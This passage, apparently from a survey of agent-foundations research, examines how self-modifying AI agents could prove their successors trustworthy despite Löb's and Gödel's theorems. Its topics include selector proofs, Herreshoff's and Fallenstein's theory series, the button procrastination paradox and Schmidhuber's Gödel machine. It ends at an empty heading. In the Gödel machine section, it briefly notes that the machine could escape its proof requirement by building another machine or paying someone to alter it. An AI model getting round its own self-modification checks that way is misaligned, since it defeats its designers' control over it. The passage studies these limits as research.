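Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, keeps PA and its usual provability predicate but objects to expressing consistency as a single sentence. He argues that the consistency of PA is an infinite list of statements: "0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", "1 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", and so on. The single sentence ¬□⊥ is stronger because, in a nonstandard model, it also covers nonstandard elements, which do not correspond to actual proofs.

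If PA is consistent, it proves every statement on the list. Artemov wants a finite proof of the whole list. Such a proof has two parts. The first is a program, called a selector, that takes any number n and writes a proof in PA of the nth statement. The second is a single proof in PA that the selector always succeeds.

Artemov's selector for PA works on one proof at a time. Like the argument for proofs of limited length, it defines truth only for sentences no more complex than those in the given proof. It then produces an argument that every line of that proof is true, so 0 = 1 cannot be one of those lines.

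A simpler example came from a question that M. Vardi asked Artemov in 2021. Let PA<sup>ω</sup> be the theory built by adding "PA is consistent" to PA, then adding a statement that the resulting theory is consistent, and so on through every finite stage. Any proof in PA<sup>ω</sup> uses only the axioms of some finite stage, and the next stage has an axiom stating that this stage is consistent, so a selector only has to find the right stage. By Gödel's theorem, PA<sup>ω</sup> still does not prove its own consistency as a single sentence.

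Artemov notes that mathematicians accept such proofs elsewhere. The textbook proof of complete induction, for example, shows how to derive the principle for any given formula, although no single sentence of PA covers all formulas. Artemov (2026) extends the conclusion to AI in *Provability of Consistency*, writing that formal systems face "no intrinsic logical barrier preventing self-verification of their actual derivations".

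One objection is that PA has proved only that every statement on the list has a proof. Concluding that all the statements are true requires the soundness schema. Heck raised another objection, that a weak theory can prove in this sense that *any* theory containing Robinson arithmetic is consistent, even PA with the extra axiom 0 = 1. This is because a finite check proves each true statement on the list, and an inconsistent theory proves them all. Artemov replied that he had introduced this notion only for comparison and was not proposing it.

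Grobner turned a similar argument by cases into an explicit selector for every recursively enumerable theory above a modest level of strength. Artemov excludes such selectors as tricks, because he also requires an informal proof of consistency from which the selector derives. He adds that logicians make the same kind of judgment when they reject Rosser's sentence as an expression of consistency. (In Chow (2019), in *Forward*, the mathematician Timothy Chow recalled an earlier attempt by Michael Detlefsen to reach the same conclusion from Rosser predicates, which Chow had found unconvincing.)

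Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, takes no side in this dispute but shows how much such proofs establish. Let F(x) be a property that a finite calculation can check for each number. Then T has a selector proof of F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on exactly when T proves

¬□⊥ → for every x, F(x).

T must be able to derive the general statement from the assumption that T is consistent. If the general statement is T's own consistency, the assumption and the conclusion are the same. This also explains why the tricks work, although Gadsby notes that Artemov would not accept every selector obtained from the equivalence.

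A selector is useful to A1 once A0 has produced a particular proof, because A1 can run the selector on that proof to obtain a second proof, which shows that the first does not end in a contradiction. But A1 could also check A0's proof directly, and when A1 has to decide whether to build A0, no such proof exists yet.

A designer could let A1 act on a selector proof instead of a proof of the general statement. For claims that a finite calculation can check, A1 could then act on anything that follows from T plus the assumption that T is consistent. This is enough for A1 to trust any such claim that A0 might prove in T using the original rule. But if A0 also uses the relaxed rule, it can assume that T is consistent too. A1 would then need assurance that T *with this assumption added* is consistent, and T has no selector proof of that, as Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently noticed.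 Using one selector to produce proofs about another does not help, because Gadsby shows that one layer of selectors can prove anything that two layers can. The relaxed rule therefore gives A1 an advantage over a more restricted successor but does not let it approve a copy of itself.

### Logics of knowledge and belief

Ahrenbach found that Löb's theorem undermines most standard logics of knowledge and belief, and responds by changing those logics rather than the agent's arithmetic. Two replacement logics avoid the theorem by dropping positive introspection, the rule that if an agent knows something, it also knows that it knows it. The corresponding rule for provability is internal necessitation.

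The two logics keep necessitation, distribution and the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, and they require the agent's beliefs to be consistent. In one, the agent may believe φ only if it doesn't believe that it doesn't know φ. Ahrenbach avoids the stronger requirement that agents believe they know everything they believe, because it would reintroduce positive introspection.

However, knowledge leads to a contradiction even without positive introspection. Philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox* discusses an old argument called the Knower paradox. Let N be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know N".

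1. If the agent knows N, then N is true, so the agent does not know N.
2. The agent therefore does not know N.
3. This is what N states, so N is a theorem.
4. By necessitation, the agent knows N, which contradicts line 2.

Ahrenbach's logics allow each of these steps for knowledge, and the paper insists that a realistic agent can consider self-referential sentences. The knowledge part of both logics is therefore inconsistent for such agents, even though it avoids Löb's theorem. The argument does not apply to belief, because a belief can be false. For the same reason, though, A1 cannot infer that an action achieves the goal from the fact that A0 believes it does.

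Dropping positive introspection also raises a practical difficulty. If A0 searches for proofs in T and has found one, a finite calculation confirms this, and ordinary arithmetic can prove that such a calculation always succeeds. A designer who describes A0 in a logic without positive introspection leaves out a fact that remains true of A0.

Another option is to restrict logic itself. Löb's derivation uses the assumption □L twice, once to obtain "if □L is provable, so is φ" and once to obtain that □L is provable. Lev Beklemishev and Daniyar Shamkanov constructed a system in a logic that restricts this reuse of assumptions, and Pakhomov cites it as a case where an abstract version of Gödel's second theorem fails. An agent built on such a logic would face the same restriction when reasoning about the registers, where one fact often has several uses.

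### Theories that no program can list

Löb's theorem is usually stated for recursively enumerable theories, where internal necessitation holds because a finite calculation can check any proof. But a predicate can satisfy internal necessitation in other ways.

Some statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture, could be refuted by a single counterexample that a finite calculation can recognize. Let PA* be PA with all the true statements of this type added as axioms. No program can list the theorems of PA*, because the list would settle whether any given program runs forever. An agent could use PA* only if it had an oracle, a device that answers such questions correctly.

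Löb's theorem still holds for PA*, by a result Gadsby sets out for predicates of this kind. A sentence φ is provable in PA* if PA proves "if y, then φ" for some true statement y of the Goldbach type. (One statement is enough because several can be joined with "and".) PA* has y as an axiom, so it proves that y is true. PA* can also verify PA's proof of "if y, then φ" by a finite calculation, so it proves that φ is provable in PA*. PA can verify this argument in general, which gives internal necessitation.

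The same reasoning works if one adds all true sentences up to any other fixed level of complexity. So even if A1 and A0 share a perfect oracle for such sentences, A1 cannot use the five-line argument to approve A0.

The theory could even be the set of *all* true sentences of arithmetic. If □φ meant "φ is true", the schema □φ → φ would hold for every φ, and A1 would have its missing step. But by Tarski's result, A1 could not express this □ in the language of T. A1 could express truth up to a fixed level of complexity, but Löb's theorem applies in that case.

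Gödel's second theorem does not apply to some theories between these cases. One example, which Pakhomov mentions and credits to Karl-Georg Niebergall, contains the sentences that follow both from PA with a soundness schema for PA and from PA*. This theory proves a natural sentence expressing its own consistency. Because it is consistent and contains PA, Gödel's theorem implies that no program can list its theorems, so an ordinary proof-searching agent could not use it.

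Schwarz extended the argument to believers who may not be machines. Here □φ means that φ follows in PA from the sentences someone believes, whether or not a program could list them. Necessitation holds because theorems of PA follow from any beliefs, and distribution holds because one can combine derivations. For internal necessitation, Schwarz assumes positive introspection, meaning that whoever believes a sentence also believes that they believe it.

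Suppose that φ follows from the beliefs A₁ to Aₙ. By introspection, the person also believes "I believe A₁" and so on up to Aₙ. PA can verify the derivation of φ from A₁ to Aₙ, so "φ follows from my beliefs" also follows from the person's beliefs. If all three conditions hold and the beliefs are consistent, the arithmetical sentence stating their consistency does not follow from them.

Schwarz concluded that such a person cannot consistently believe that their mathematical beliefs are consistent. A commenter objected that someone whose only mathematical belief is 0 = 0 might also believe "my mathematical beliefs are consistent" without believing the very long arithmetical sentence that expresses it. Schwarz accepted the objection, but it does not affect the result about the arithmetical sentence. A1 would need that sentence or a stronger one, since its approval has to be a theorem about A0.

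In all these cases the theory stays fixed. In 1975 the logician Robert Jeroslow described "experimental logics", which can adopt axioms and later withdraw them. Their theorems are the sentences they eventually accept permanently. A simple system of this kind starts with the axioms of PA in a fixed order and keeps searching for contradictions. If it derives one from the first hundred axioms, it permanently drops the hundredth and everything after it and continues with the first ninety-nine.

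The axioms that this system never drops are exactly those that count under Feferman's definition, so PA proves that they are consistent. If PA is consistent, the system never drops an axiom, so its permanent theorems are those of PA, including this consistency statement. A revisable theory can thus prove its own consistency, in the sense that it proves that its permanent axioms do not contradict each other.

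But A0 cannot wait indefinitely to learn which axioms are permanent before it acts. A1 can prove that the permanent axioms are consistent, but it cannot prove in general that the axioms A0 is using when it acts are among them. If A0 enters 3 and 5 because of an axiom that it later withdraws, it will be too late to change the entry. Logical inductors do not have to accept or reject a sentence outright, because they assign probabilities to sentences and keep revising them.

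## Theories and goals with an unspecified limit

A parent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, but after seven rewrites its descendants are down to T₀. Herreshoff found a way to number the theories in the opposite direction. In this series, given in the 2013 paper on tiling agents, S₀ proves the soundness schema for S₁, S₁ proves it for S₂, and so on. Each agent's successor uses the next theory, and because the numbers go up, the series has no last member.

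### Counting upward

In the simplest version, Sₙ consists of PA and, for every sentence φ, the axiom

if Sₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ.

This definition seems to have no starting point, since S₀ refers to S₁, S₁ refers to S₂, and so on. In *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, Stiennon wrote up a proof by Will Sawin and Fallenstein that exactly one series of theories fits the definition.

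Unfortunately, every theory in this series is inconsistent. Let K be the sentence "at least one theory in the series is consistent", and let PA + K be PA with K added as an axiom. The theory PA + K supports the following argument.

1. Some Sₙ is consistent. This is K.
2. Sₙ proves that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent, which is the axiom above with ⊥ in place of φ. So Sₙ proves K.
3. Sₙ contains PA and proves K, so it proves everything that PA + K proves.
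4. A contradiction in PA + K would therefore also be a contradiction in Sₙ. Since Sₙ is consistent, so is PA + K.

PA + K thus proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent, which means PA refutes K. Since PA proves only truths, no theory in the series is consistent.

*Waterfall Truth Predicates* tries the same reversal with truth. Tarski's result allows a hierarchy of languages in which each defines truth for the languages below it. The post reverses the hierarchy, so that each truth predicate covers sentences containing predicates with higher numbers. This resembles Yablo's paradox, in which everyone in an endless queue says that everyone behind them is speaking falsely. The post shows that a theory with these predicates can prove that the next theory is sound, which leads back to the inconsistent series.

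### A condition that always holds

Herreshoff's repair attaches a condition to each axiom. It uses ZF, a standard axiom system for set theory that is much stronger than PA. Besides the axioms of PA, Sₙ now has, for every φ, the axiom

if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then (if Sₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ).

If ZF is consistent, the condition is true for every n, and PA can prove it for any particular n by a finite check. For example, S₇ proves that the number 7 does not code a contradiction, and so proves the whole soundness schema for S₈. This gives an agent that uses S₇ the missing step for approving a successor that uses S₈.

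The argument about K now fails at line 2, which states that Sₙ proves the consistency of Sₙ₊₁ for an n about which nothing further is assumed. To establish this, PA + K would have to prove that no number at all codes a contradiction in ZF, and the argument doesn't show how it could.

To see that the repaired theories are consistent, suppose that ZF is inconsistent and that 3 is the smallest number that codes a contradiction in it. The condition then fails for S₃, so its extra axioms have no effect and S₃ amounts to PA. S₂ is PA with the soundness schema for PA, S₁ has the schema for S₂, and S₀ has the schema for S₁. ZF can prove that every finite tower of this kind is consistent, so the argument works for any number in place of 3. ZF therefore proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then S₀ is consistent".

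Suppose that S₀ were inconsistent. A finite calculation would confirm this, so ZF would prove it, and would therefore prove that ZF is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, ZF would then be inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, S₀ is too. The other theories are then also consistent, because if Sₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Sₙ would prove both that Sₙ₊₁ is inconsistent and that it is consistent.

As a strange side effect of the repair, every Sₙ proves that ZF is *inconsistent*. If we add "ZF is consistent" to PA and to every theory in the series, the condition holds for all numbers at once, so the enlarged PA can prove that each enlarged theory proves the consistency of the next. The argument about K then works again, and every enlarged theory is inconsistent. Since adding "ZF is consistent" to Sₙ produces a contradiction, Sₙ refutes that sentence.

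An agent that reasons in S₀ therefore believes that its line of successors will eventually reach a number that codes a contradiction in ZF. The theory would then shrink to PA, and the agent using it could no longer approve a successor by the same argument. If ZF is consistent, no such number exists. S₀ is still consistent, because refuting "some number codes a contradiction in ZF" would require checking every number.

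### Sound theories with narrower trust

Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes a version without the false theorem, developed with Paul Christiano at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. Let Rₙ be PA with just one extra axiom:

if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Rₙ₊₁ is consistent.

ZFC is ZF with the axiom of choice. A similar argument shows that all these theories are consistent if ZFC is. The extra axioms are then true, so the theories are also sound.

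Consistency is weaker than soundness, but it still rules out proofs of false Π₁ sentences. A Π₁ sentence states that every number has some property that a finite calculation can check, as Goldbach's conjecture does. In a computable world, "nobody ever enters 3 and 5 in the registers" is such a sentence. A consistent theory cannot prove it if it is false, because a finite calculation would reveal the entry and contradict the proof.

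Rₙ can carry out this argument, so it proves the soundness schema for Rₙ₊₁ restricted to Π₁ sentences. This is enough for tiling if the goal G is Π₁ and a finite calculation can determine whether the successor performs b, because b → G is then Π₁ too. Fallenstein's example of such a goal is "do not destroy the world".

The restriction also blocks the argument that produced the false theorem, because that argument requires the soundness schema for the sentence "ZF is inconsistent". This sentence states that some number codes a contradiction, so it is not Π₁.

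Each successor still has a slightly weaker theory than its parent. Rₙ proves everything that Rₙ₊₁ proves, because the extra axiom of Rₙ₊₁ is Π₁. Rₙ also proves that Rₙ₊₁ is consistent, which Rₙ₊₁ cannot prove. But logicians also measure the strength of theories more coarsely, by assigning them ordinals. These ordinals cannot rise along the series or keep falling forever, so from some point on they stay the same. According to Fallenstein, an agent can begin from that point a line of successors of any length whose theories are all equally strong by this measure.

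ZFC is not essential either. The condition can instead be that n does not code a contradiction in R₀ itself. The consistency of the series then follows from the consistency of the theories one gets by starting with PA and repeatedly adding the statement that the previous theory is consistent.

Two results in logic limit how far this trust can extend. A theory is 2-consistent if it stays consistent when one adds every true sentence of the form "for every x there is a y such that …", where a finite calculation can check the rest. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) explains that no program can list an endless series of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories in which each proves the 2-consistency of the next. Since Herreshoff's theories prove the full soundness schema for their successors, at least one of them is not 2-consistent, and every theory before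 it proves a falsehood. The same holds from any point in the series onward, so all of Herreshoff's theories are unsound, as are all the theories in any other series of this kind that a program can list.

Łełyk and Walsh study whether this result also applies to series that no program can list, and find that the answer depends partly on how complex the series is. *An incompleteness theorem via ordinal analysis* (2021) rules out even many of these series when the trust covers a much larger class of sentences, those that make claims about all sets of numbers.

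### One theory with an unknown number

Another of Fallenstein's designs, which the 2013 paper calls parametric polymorphism, lets the parent and successor use exactly the same theory. (In programming, this term describes code that works for data of any type.) Add to PA a new symbol, κ, which stands for some natural number, without any axiom that specifies which one. Let T<sub>κ</sub> be the resulting theory, together with the following axiom for every formula φ(κ):

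κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1)).

Here □ refers to proofs in T<sub>κ</sub>. In words, if T<sub>κ</sub> proves something about κ, then the same thing is true of κ − 1, unless κ is 0. For example, if T<sub>κ</sub> proves that the registers are safe for κ steps, it follows only that they are safe for κ − 1 steps.

These axioms are true no matter which natural number κ stands for. The proof is by induction.

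- If κ stands for 0, the condition κ > 0 fails, so every axiom of this form is true.
- Suppose that all the axioms are true when κ stands for n. The rules of inference preserve truth, so all the theorems are true as well. In particular, if T<sub>κ</sub> proves φ(κ), then φ(n) is true. When κ stands for n + 1, this is exactly what the axiom states, since κ − 1 is then n. So the axioms are also true for n + 1.

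T<sub>κ</sub> is therefore consistent, and anything it proves about κ is true of every natural number. Löb's theorem still applies to it, but the schema no longer has the form □φ → φ. If φ does not mention κ, the schema gives κ > 0 → (□φ → φ). With ⊥ for φ, T<sub>κ</sub> proves "if κ > 0, then T<sub>κ</sub> is consistent". It therefore cannot prove κ > 0, since it would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

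### Safe for κ steps

If the agents kept the 2013 goal, this condition would let A1 conclude only "if κ > 0, then b → G" from A0's proof of b → G. The designer could let agents act on that weaker conclusion, but A1's parent would then get the condition κ > 1, the grandparent κ > 2, and so on. Each successor would therefore have a smaller allowance than its parent, as it did with boxes.

Fallenstein's solution is to put κ into the goal. An agent that acts at time t no longer has to prove that its action leads to "G or ∅", but only that it leads to "G, or no action up to time t + κ". For example, let three agents, A2, A1 and A0, act at times 0, 1 and 2. A2 can build A1, A1 can build A0, and only A0 can enter numbers in the registers. Let Safe(s) be the sentence "G, or nobody has entered anything by time s". An agent may perform an action b at time t only if

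T<sub>κ</sub> ⊢ b → Safe(t + κ).

A0 can enter 2 and 6 because T<sub>κ</sub> proves that this achieves G. A1 does not know which numbers A0 will choose, but it can reason in T<sub>κ</sub> as follows.

1. If A0 performs an action b, then □(b → Safe(2 + κ)). This comes from A0's code.
2. If κ > 0, then b → Safe(1 + κ). This is the schema applied to line 1, because 2 + (κ − 1) is 1 + κ.
3. If κ > 0, building A0 leads to Safe(1 + κ). Line 2 covers every action A0 might take. If A0 takes none, nobody enters anything.
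4. If κ = 0, then Safe(1 + κ) is Safe(1). This holds because nobody can enter anything before time 2.
5. In either case, building A0 leads to Safe(1 + κ).

Line 5 is what A1's rule requires at time 1. A2 can approve A1 by the same argument, with every time one step earlier, and concludes that building A1 leads to Safe(κ). An earlier agent could approve A2 in the same way, so the design tiles. However, the agents no longer all have the same sentence as their goal. A0's conclusion reaches one step further into the future than A1's, and the schema makes up for exactly this difference. All the agents share one constant, whereas each of Weaver's agents had its own.

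A2's conclusion covers the moment when A0 enters its numbers if κ is 2, but stops one step too early if κ is 1. A2 cannot tell whether κ is 1 or 2, but the designer can reason from outside that A2's conclusion holds for every value of κ, so nobody ever makes a bad entry.

The agent cannot rule out that κ is 0 and that the theory it is using is inconsistent. In the comments on the 2014 post *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, Nate Soares explained that such agents think they might become inconsistent after κ steps, but do not mind because their goal does not extend beyond that point.

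The agent cannot exploit the limit. Suppose that some action would start a fire ten steps later. An agent whose goal covers only the next nine steps could approve the action, but an agent that uses T<sub>κ</sub> could not, because it would have to prove that no fire will start within κ steps, which is false if κ is 20.

The same ignorance makes it hard to plan for benefits. An agent that cannot prove κ > 0 cannot prove that an investment will pay off within κ steps. The 2014 post's author wanted agents that could prove useful lower bounds on how well a plan would do, and objected that they could not do so if only the next κ steps counted. (Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar later studied "model polymorphism" in a proof assistant, in a 2015 paper that Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) covers.)

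### The button that nobody presses

In the button example from Fallenstein and Soares, an agent wants a button pressed, now or later. It can press the button itself or leave it to its next version, which faces the same choice. In the formal version, pressing is worth 1, and waiting is worth whatever the next version's choice is worth. The agent's fallback is to press, but under their rule it may wait if it can prove that waiting is worth at least 1.

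An agent whose theory contains its own soundness schema can justify waiting. The next version either presses the button or has a proof that waiting is worth at least 1, and the schema lets the agent rely on that proof. Each version can reason this way, so none of them presses the button. The value of waiting then depends on the next version's choice, which is also to wait. The equation for that value therefore only sets the value of waiting equal to itself and never includes an actual press.

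Herreshoff's theories are consistent and lead to the same result, so the inconsistency of the earlier theory is not needed to produce it. Suppose agent n uses Sₙ. It waits if it can prove that someone will press the button after it waits, and otherwise presses the button itself. If agent n waits, agent n + 1 either presses the button or has a proof in Sₙ₊₁ that someone will. Sₙ proves the soundness schema for Sₙ₊₁, so agent n concludes that someone will press the button, and waits.

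The agents' plan seems reasonable because they falsely expect that some later agent's number will code a contradiction in ZF. That agent would have only PA and could not trust its successor, so it would press the button. No such agent ever comes, but the theories stay consistent because no finite calculation can show that nobody will *ever* press the button.

"Someone presses the button at some time" is a Σ₁ sentence, which states that some number has a property that a finite calculation can check. A Π₁ sentence states that every number has such a property. A consistent theory cannot prove a false Π₁ sentence, because a counterexample appears at a definite time, but it may prove a false Σ₁ sentence, which has no such counterexample. The goal "never let X happen" is Π₁, and "make X happen at some time" is Σ₁. Computer scientists make a similar distinction between safety and liveness properties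 of programs.

In Fallenstein's sound series, an agent can trust its successor's proofs about goals of the first type, but not a proof from its successor that someone will press the button. The agent therefore can't justify waiting, and presses the button itself. Agents that use T<sub>κ</sub> also avoid the mistake if their goal is that someone presses the button by time t + κ. Since κ may be 0, a proof that waiting achieves this goal would have to show that someone has already pressed the button.

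These agents are now too impatient. If the button will not work until time 5, an agent at time 0 may have good reason to wait but cannot prove that waiting is acceptable. A deadline solves this. "Someone presses the button by time 10" is equivalent to "time 10 never passes with the button unpressed", which is a goal of the first type. The agents can then delay, but not past time 10.

### Making later rewards count less

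Fallenstein and Soares proposed a way to avoid a fixed deadline. Their agent uses the sound series and receives a utility between 0 and 1 at every time step, but later steps are weighted less. The weights must add up to a finite total, such as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. The agent may take a suggested action if it can prove that the action's weighted utility over all time is at least as high as the fallback's.

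A comparison between two infinite sums does not look like a Π₁ sentence, but Fallenstein and Soares showed that it can be written as one. The comparison holds exactly when the following is true for every pair of cutoff times m and n:

(the action's weighted utility up to step m) + (all the weight after step m) ≥ (the fallback's weighted utility up to step n).

The left side uses the best possible outcome for the action after step m, and the right side uses the worst possible outcome for the fallback after step n. If the utilities and weights are computable fractions and the total weight is a known fraction, a finite calculation can check the inequality for any given m and n. So an agent that uses Rₙ can trust a successor's proof in Rₙ₊₁ of such an inequality.

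Suppose every step from the press onward is worth 1 and every earlier step is worth 0. Pressing at once has a total value of 1. For waiting to be at least as good, the inequality must hold with m = 1 and n = 2, which gives 0 + 1/2 ≥ 1/2 + 1/4. This is false, so a sound theory cannot prove that waiting is good enough, and the agent presses the button.

The agent can still wait when there is something to gain. Suppose pressing now yields a utility of 0.001 per step, and this amount doubles with every delay. The agent loses nothing by waiting, because each delay halves the remaining weight but doubles the utility. But utility cannot exceed 1, so the amount can double only nine times, to 0.512. After that, further delay cannot raise the utility enough to make up for the lost time.

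Fallenstein and Soares only sketched how to extend their result on self-modification to this design, and considered a fully satisfying solution an open problem. The design also changes what the agent cares about, because its weights give everything after the twentieth step less than a millionth of the total. In the comments on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, its author asked whether a wonderful civilization that eventually died out could, if it lasted long enough, be almost as good as one that lasted indefinitely. Someone who answers no has a goal that no weighting of this kind can represent.

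### Does the button example matter?

*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* shows that the problem does not depend on proofs. A reflective oracle is an idealized device that answers questions about the output of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. In the post, each agent must press the button if the oracle gives a probability below 1 that a later agent will press it. Otherwise, the agent may either press the button or not.

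Suppose the oracle gave a probability below 1 that agent 5 or some later agent presses the button. The probability that agent 6 or a later one presses it would then also be below 1, so agent 5 would have to press it, and the oracle should have given a probability of 1. The only consistent answer is therefore that someone from agent 5 onward will certainly press the button, and the same argument applies to every other agent. But this answer is also consistent with nobody pressing it, because each agent can then wait.

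One commenter on the post compared the paradox to an induction without a base case. Each agent leaves the task to its successor, and nothing ensures that any agent ever acts. The problem disappears if the universe is finite, or if the first agent sets up a countdown that each successor has to continue. Another commenter found it hard to take seriously a failure that requires an infinite future. Another comment suggested that a person immediately sees the need to press the button now, so a model that doesn't include this leaves out something about how people reason. For the post's author, the problem was that designs that do press the button lack a desirable kind of trust in their successors, while reflective oracles, which might supply that trust, fail the button test.

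The objection reduces the practical importance of the example. If all the agents know that step 1,000 is the last, the final agent will press the button, and the earlier ones can rely on that. The result is a long delay rather than a failure, though with no margin if something goes wrong at the end. But the example is still a useful test for a theory of self-trust, because it shows whether agents accept a promise that nobody has to keep.

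### Deadlines chosen later

A countdown from a fixed number requires the first agent to decide how long the task may take. A countdown through the ordinals also always ends, but the first agent does not have to know when. The first infinite ordinal, ω, is larger than every natural number, and any step down from it leads to a natural number. A countdown that starts at ω therefore lets the next agent choose any finite deadline, after which the agents count down as usual. If the countdown starts at ω + ω, the agents can first choose how long to delay choosing the deadline.

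*Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* tried to apply this idea to κ. Its author had already modified Fallenstein's design so that κ was no longer a time limit in the goal. In that version, agents can ask an oracle whether κ is greater than a given number n. If the answer is yes, they may act on a proof that begins "if κ > n". The oracle always answers yes, but the agents believe that κ is an ordinary number and that their line of successors will end. Replacing κ with an ordinal was meant to let them prove that the line could continue forever.

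The author later added a note that the ordinal version does not work. The soundness step replaces κ with κ − 1, but ω has no immediate predecessor, and the agent cannot tell whether its ordinal has one. Soares noted in the comments that a simple extension to ordinals would add little power anyway, since every descending chain of ordinals is finite. A more elaborate version by Fallenstein can express the goal of eventually completing a task, and it gives the agents some time before they have to commit to a deadline. Some goals are still difficult to express, for reasons closely related to the button example.

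The oracle version without ordinals tiles for any goal, and its author considered it an improvement on Herreshoff's series because it does not depend on an arbitrary unprovable sentence. But its agents never press the button either. The author proposed accepting this and restricting the goals to those where any failure becomes certain after finitely many steps. For example, a goal may require an agent to output 1, 2, 5, 10 and so on, following m² + 1, and let it depart from the sequence only by first outputting a 0. Any failure is then certain as soon as the agent outputs a wrong number.

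For goals with degrees of success, the author correspondingly requires that utility not drop suddenly in the limit. If pressing the button after any finite delay is worth 1, then waiting forever must be worth at least 1. The original button goal violates this requirement because every finite delay is worth 1 but waiting forever is worth 0.

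## Programs that change themselves only after a proof

The designs described so far start from the 2013 obstacle and change a theory or a rule to get around it. Other researchers, for other reasons, have designed programs that change themselves only after a formal proof. Whether these programs face the obstacle depends on what they have to prove.

### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003, ten years before the paper on tiling agents. It is a computer that may rewrite any part of its software once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. *Gödel Machines* describes two programs that run side by side at the start. A problem solver deals with the environment and can be any existing learning algorithm, while a proof searcher looks for rewrites.

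The searcher's axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, the goal and whatever the designer knows about the environment. The goal is a utility function, typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. The software can contain a full description of itself without circularity, much as a program can print its own text.

The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. Such a program can add a line to a proof only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what the machine's memory contains at that moment, so no invalid line can get in. It can also write a candidate rewrite, called switchprog. A single bit, switchbit, starts at 0. The machine sets it to 1 and hands control to switchprog only after it has proved the *target theorem*:

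u(state at time t with switchbit = 1) > u(state at time t with switchbit = 0).

Here u is the utility function, and the state covers both the machine and its environment. The time t lies slightly in the future, because checking the proof and switching take time. The theorem states that running switchprog at time t is worth more than leaving the software unchanged, which includes continuing the search.

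Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem states that any rewrite adopted in this way is worth more than waiting for the searcher to find another. If switchbit stays at 0, the machine can still adopt rewrites it finds later, so the right side of the inequality includes their value. If one of them were worth waiting for, the right side would exceed the left and the target theorem would be false. The optimality is relative to the initial searcher and its axioms, since the machine can't adopt an improvement without proving it.

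Schmidhuber assumes that the theory is consistent. Consistency is enough if a finite calculation could settle the comparison, as in a computable world with a known end. In general, the argument needs the theory to be sound, which the designer has to take on trust, as in the 2013 design.

The Gödel machine also drops the premise that one rule covers all actions. Only rewrites need a proof, and the problem solver may do anything else without one. As with the split rule, the agent could avoid the proof requirement by acting on the outside world. The problem solver could build a second machine, or pay someone to alter the first, without a proof of the target theorem.

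### Better than carrying on

The 2013 agent satisfices, since it accepts any action that it can prove achieves G. A maximizing agent would have to show that no other action is better. The Gödel machine takes a middle course that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call *meliorizing*, in which an agent has a default and switches whenever it can prove that a new option is better. (Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed version with ≥ in place of >, under which the machine may adopt any rewrite that it can prove does no harm.)

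Yudkowsky and Herreshoff objected that beating the default can be a very low standard. In their example, an asteroid threatens the Earth, and the agent finds a rewrite that would save 1,000 people but permanently halt its own improvement. If nobody survives under the default, this rewrite counts as better, and the agent may adopt it even though a little more thought might have saved everyone.

This objection can be answered for the Gödel machine, because its default includes the rest of its search. If the search would go on to save everyone, the target theorem for the smaller rescue is false, and a sound theory does not prove it. If the search would find nothing in time, giving it up is the right choice. *2006* (2007), a survey of AI's past and future, accordingly says that even a rewrite that destroys the proof searcher can be globally optimal. The objection is stronger against an agent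 with a simpler default, such as whatever its current problem solver would do without further search.

But with the stronger default, the machine can't prove the target theorem without an upper bound on what its own search might achieve. Fallenstein and Soares argue that it can't prove such a bound, because it can't prove that its theory is consistent. An inconsistent theory would prove the target theorem for every rewrite, including the best possible one, and the search might find that one first. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than continuing to search.

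In the asteroid example, the rewrite is worth 1,000 lives, but the theory does not rule out that continuing to search would save billions. The machine therefore does not make the rewrite, even if its search would find nothing and everyone would die. The relaxed version helps only if the machine can prove that a rewrite is as good as the best possible policy.

### Rewrites that lead to further rewrites

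The left side of the inequality, the value of switchprog, can also cause problems. If switchprog contains no proof searcher, its value depends only on what it does in the environment, which the machine may be able to work out. Löb's theorem becomes relevant when switchprog is another Gödel machine with the same theory, because its value also depends on the rewrites it will adopt.

Let q be one of those later rewrites and τ(q) its target theorem. From switchprog's code, the first machine can prove that if switchprog adopts q, then □τ(q). To count q as an improvement, it needs τ(q) itself, and so needs

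□τ(q) → τ(q).

This is the same missing step as in the five-line argument, with "q is better than carrying on" in place of "b achieves G". By Löb's theorem, the machine can prove this step for a rewrite only if it can already prove that rewrite's target theorem.

Schmidhuber's example of an easy target theorem shows how much this excludes. Suppose a rewrite doubles the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines and takes almost no time to install. Schmidhuber suggests the machine may be able to prove that this is worthwhile without calculating any utilities. A faster searcher finds the same proofs sooner, which helps if the rewrites they allow are improvements. But if one of those proofs had a false conclusion, the faster searcher would only do the damage sooner. A proof that the speed-up is worthwhile would have to rule out this case or show that it does not matter.

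Schmidhuber addressed the worry that later changes might be destructive by arguing that utility covers the machine's whole future. A proof of the target theorem therefore covers all later changes too, and no separate proof is needed at each "meta-level". This correctly describes what such a proof would establish, but it does not show that the machine can find one. The Global Optimality Theorem therefore still holds despite the Löbian obstacle, but it applies to far fewer rewrites.

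Fallenstein and Soares note that a Gödel machine could still rewrite itself into systems with weaker theories, with the usual result that the theories run out. A limit on the machine's memory also limits the length of its proofs, so it could vouch for them in the way described earlier, provided that the argument fits into the same memory. (The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later system, avoids proofs altogether and tests its changes.)

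### Proof checkers that verify proof checkers

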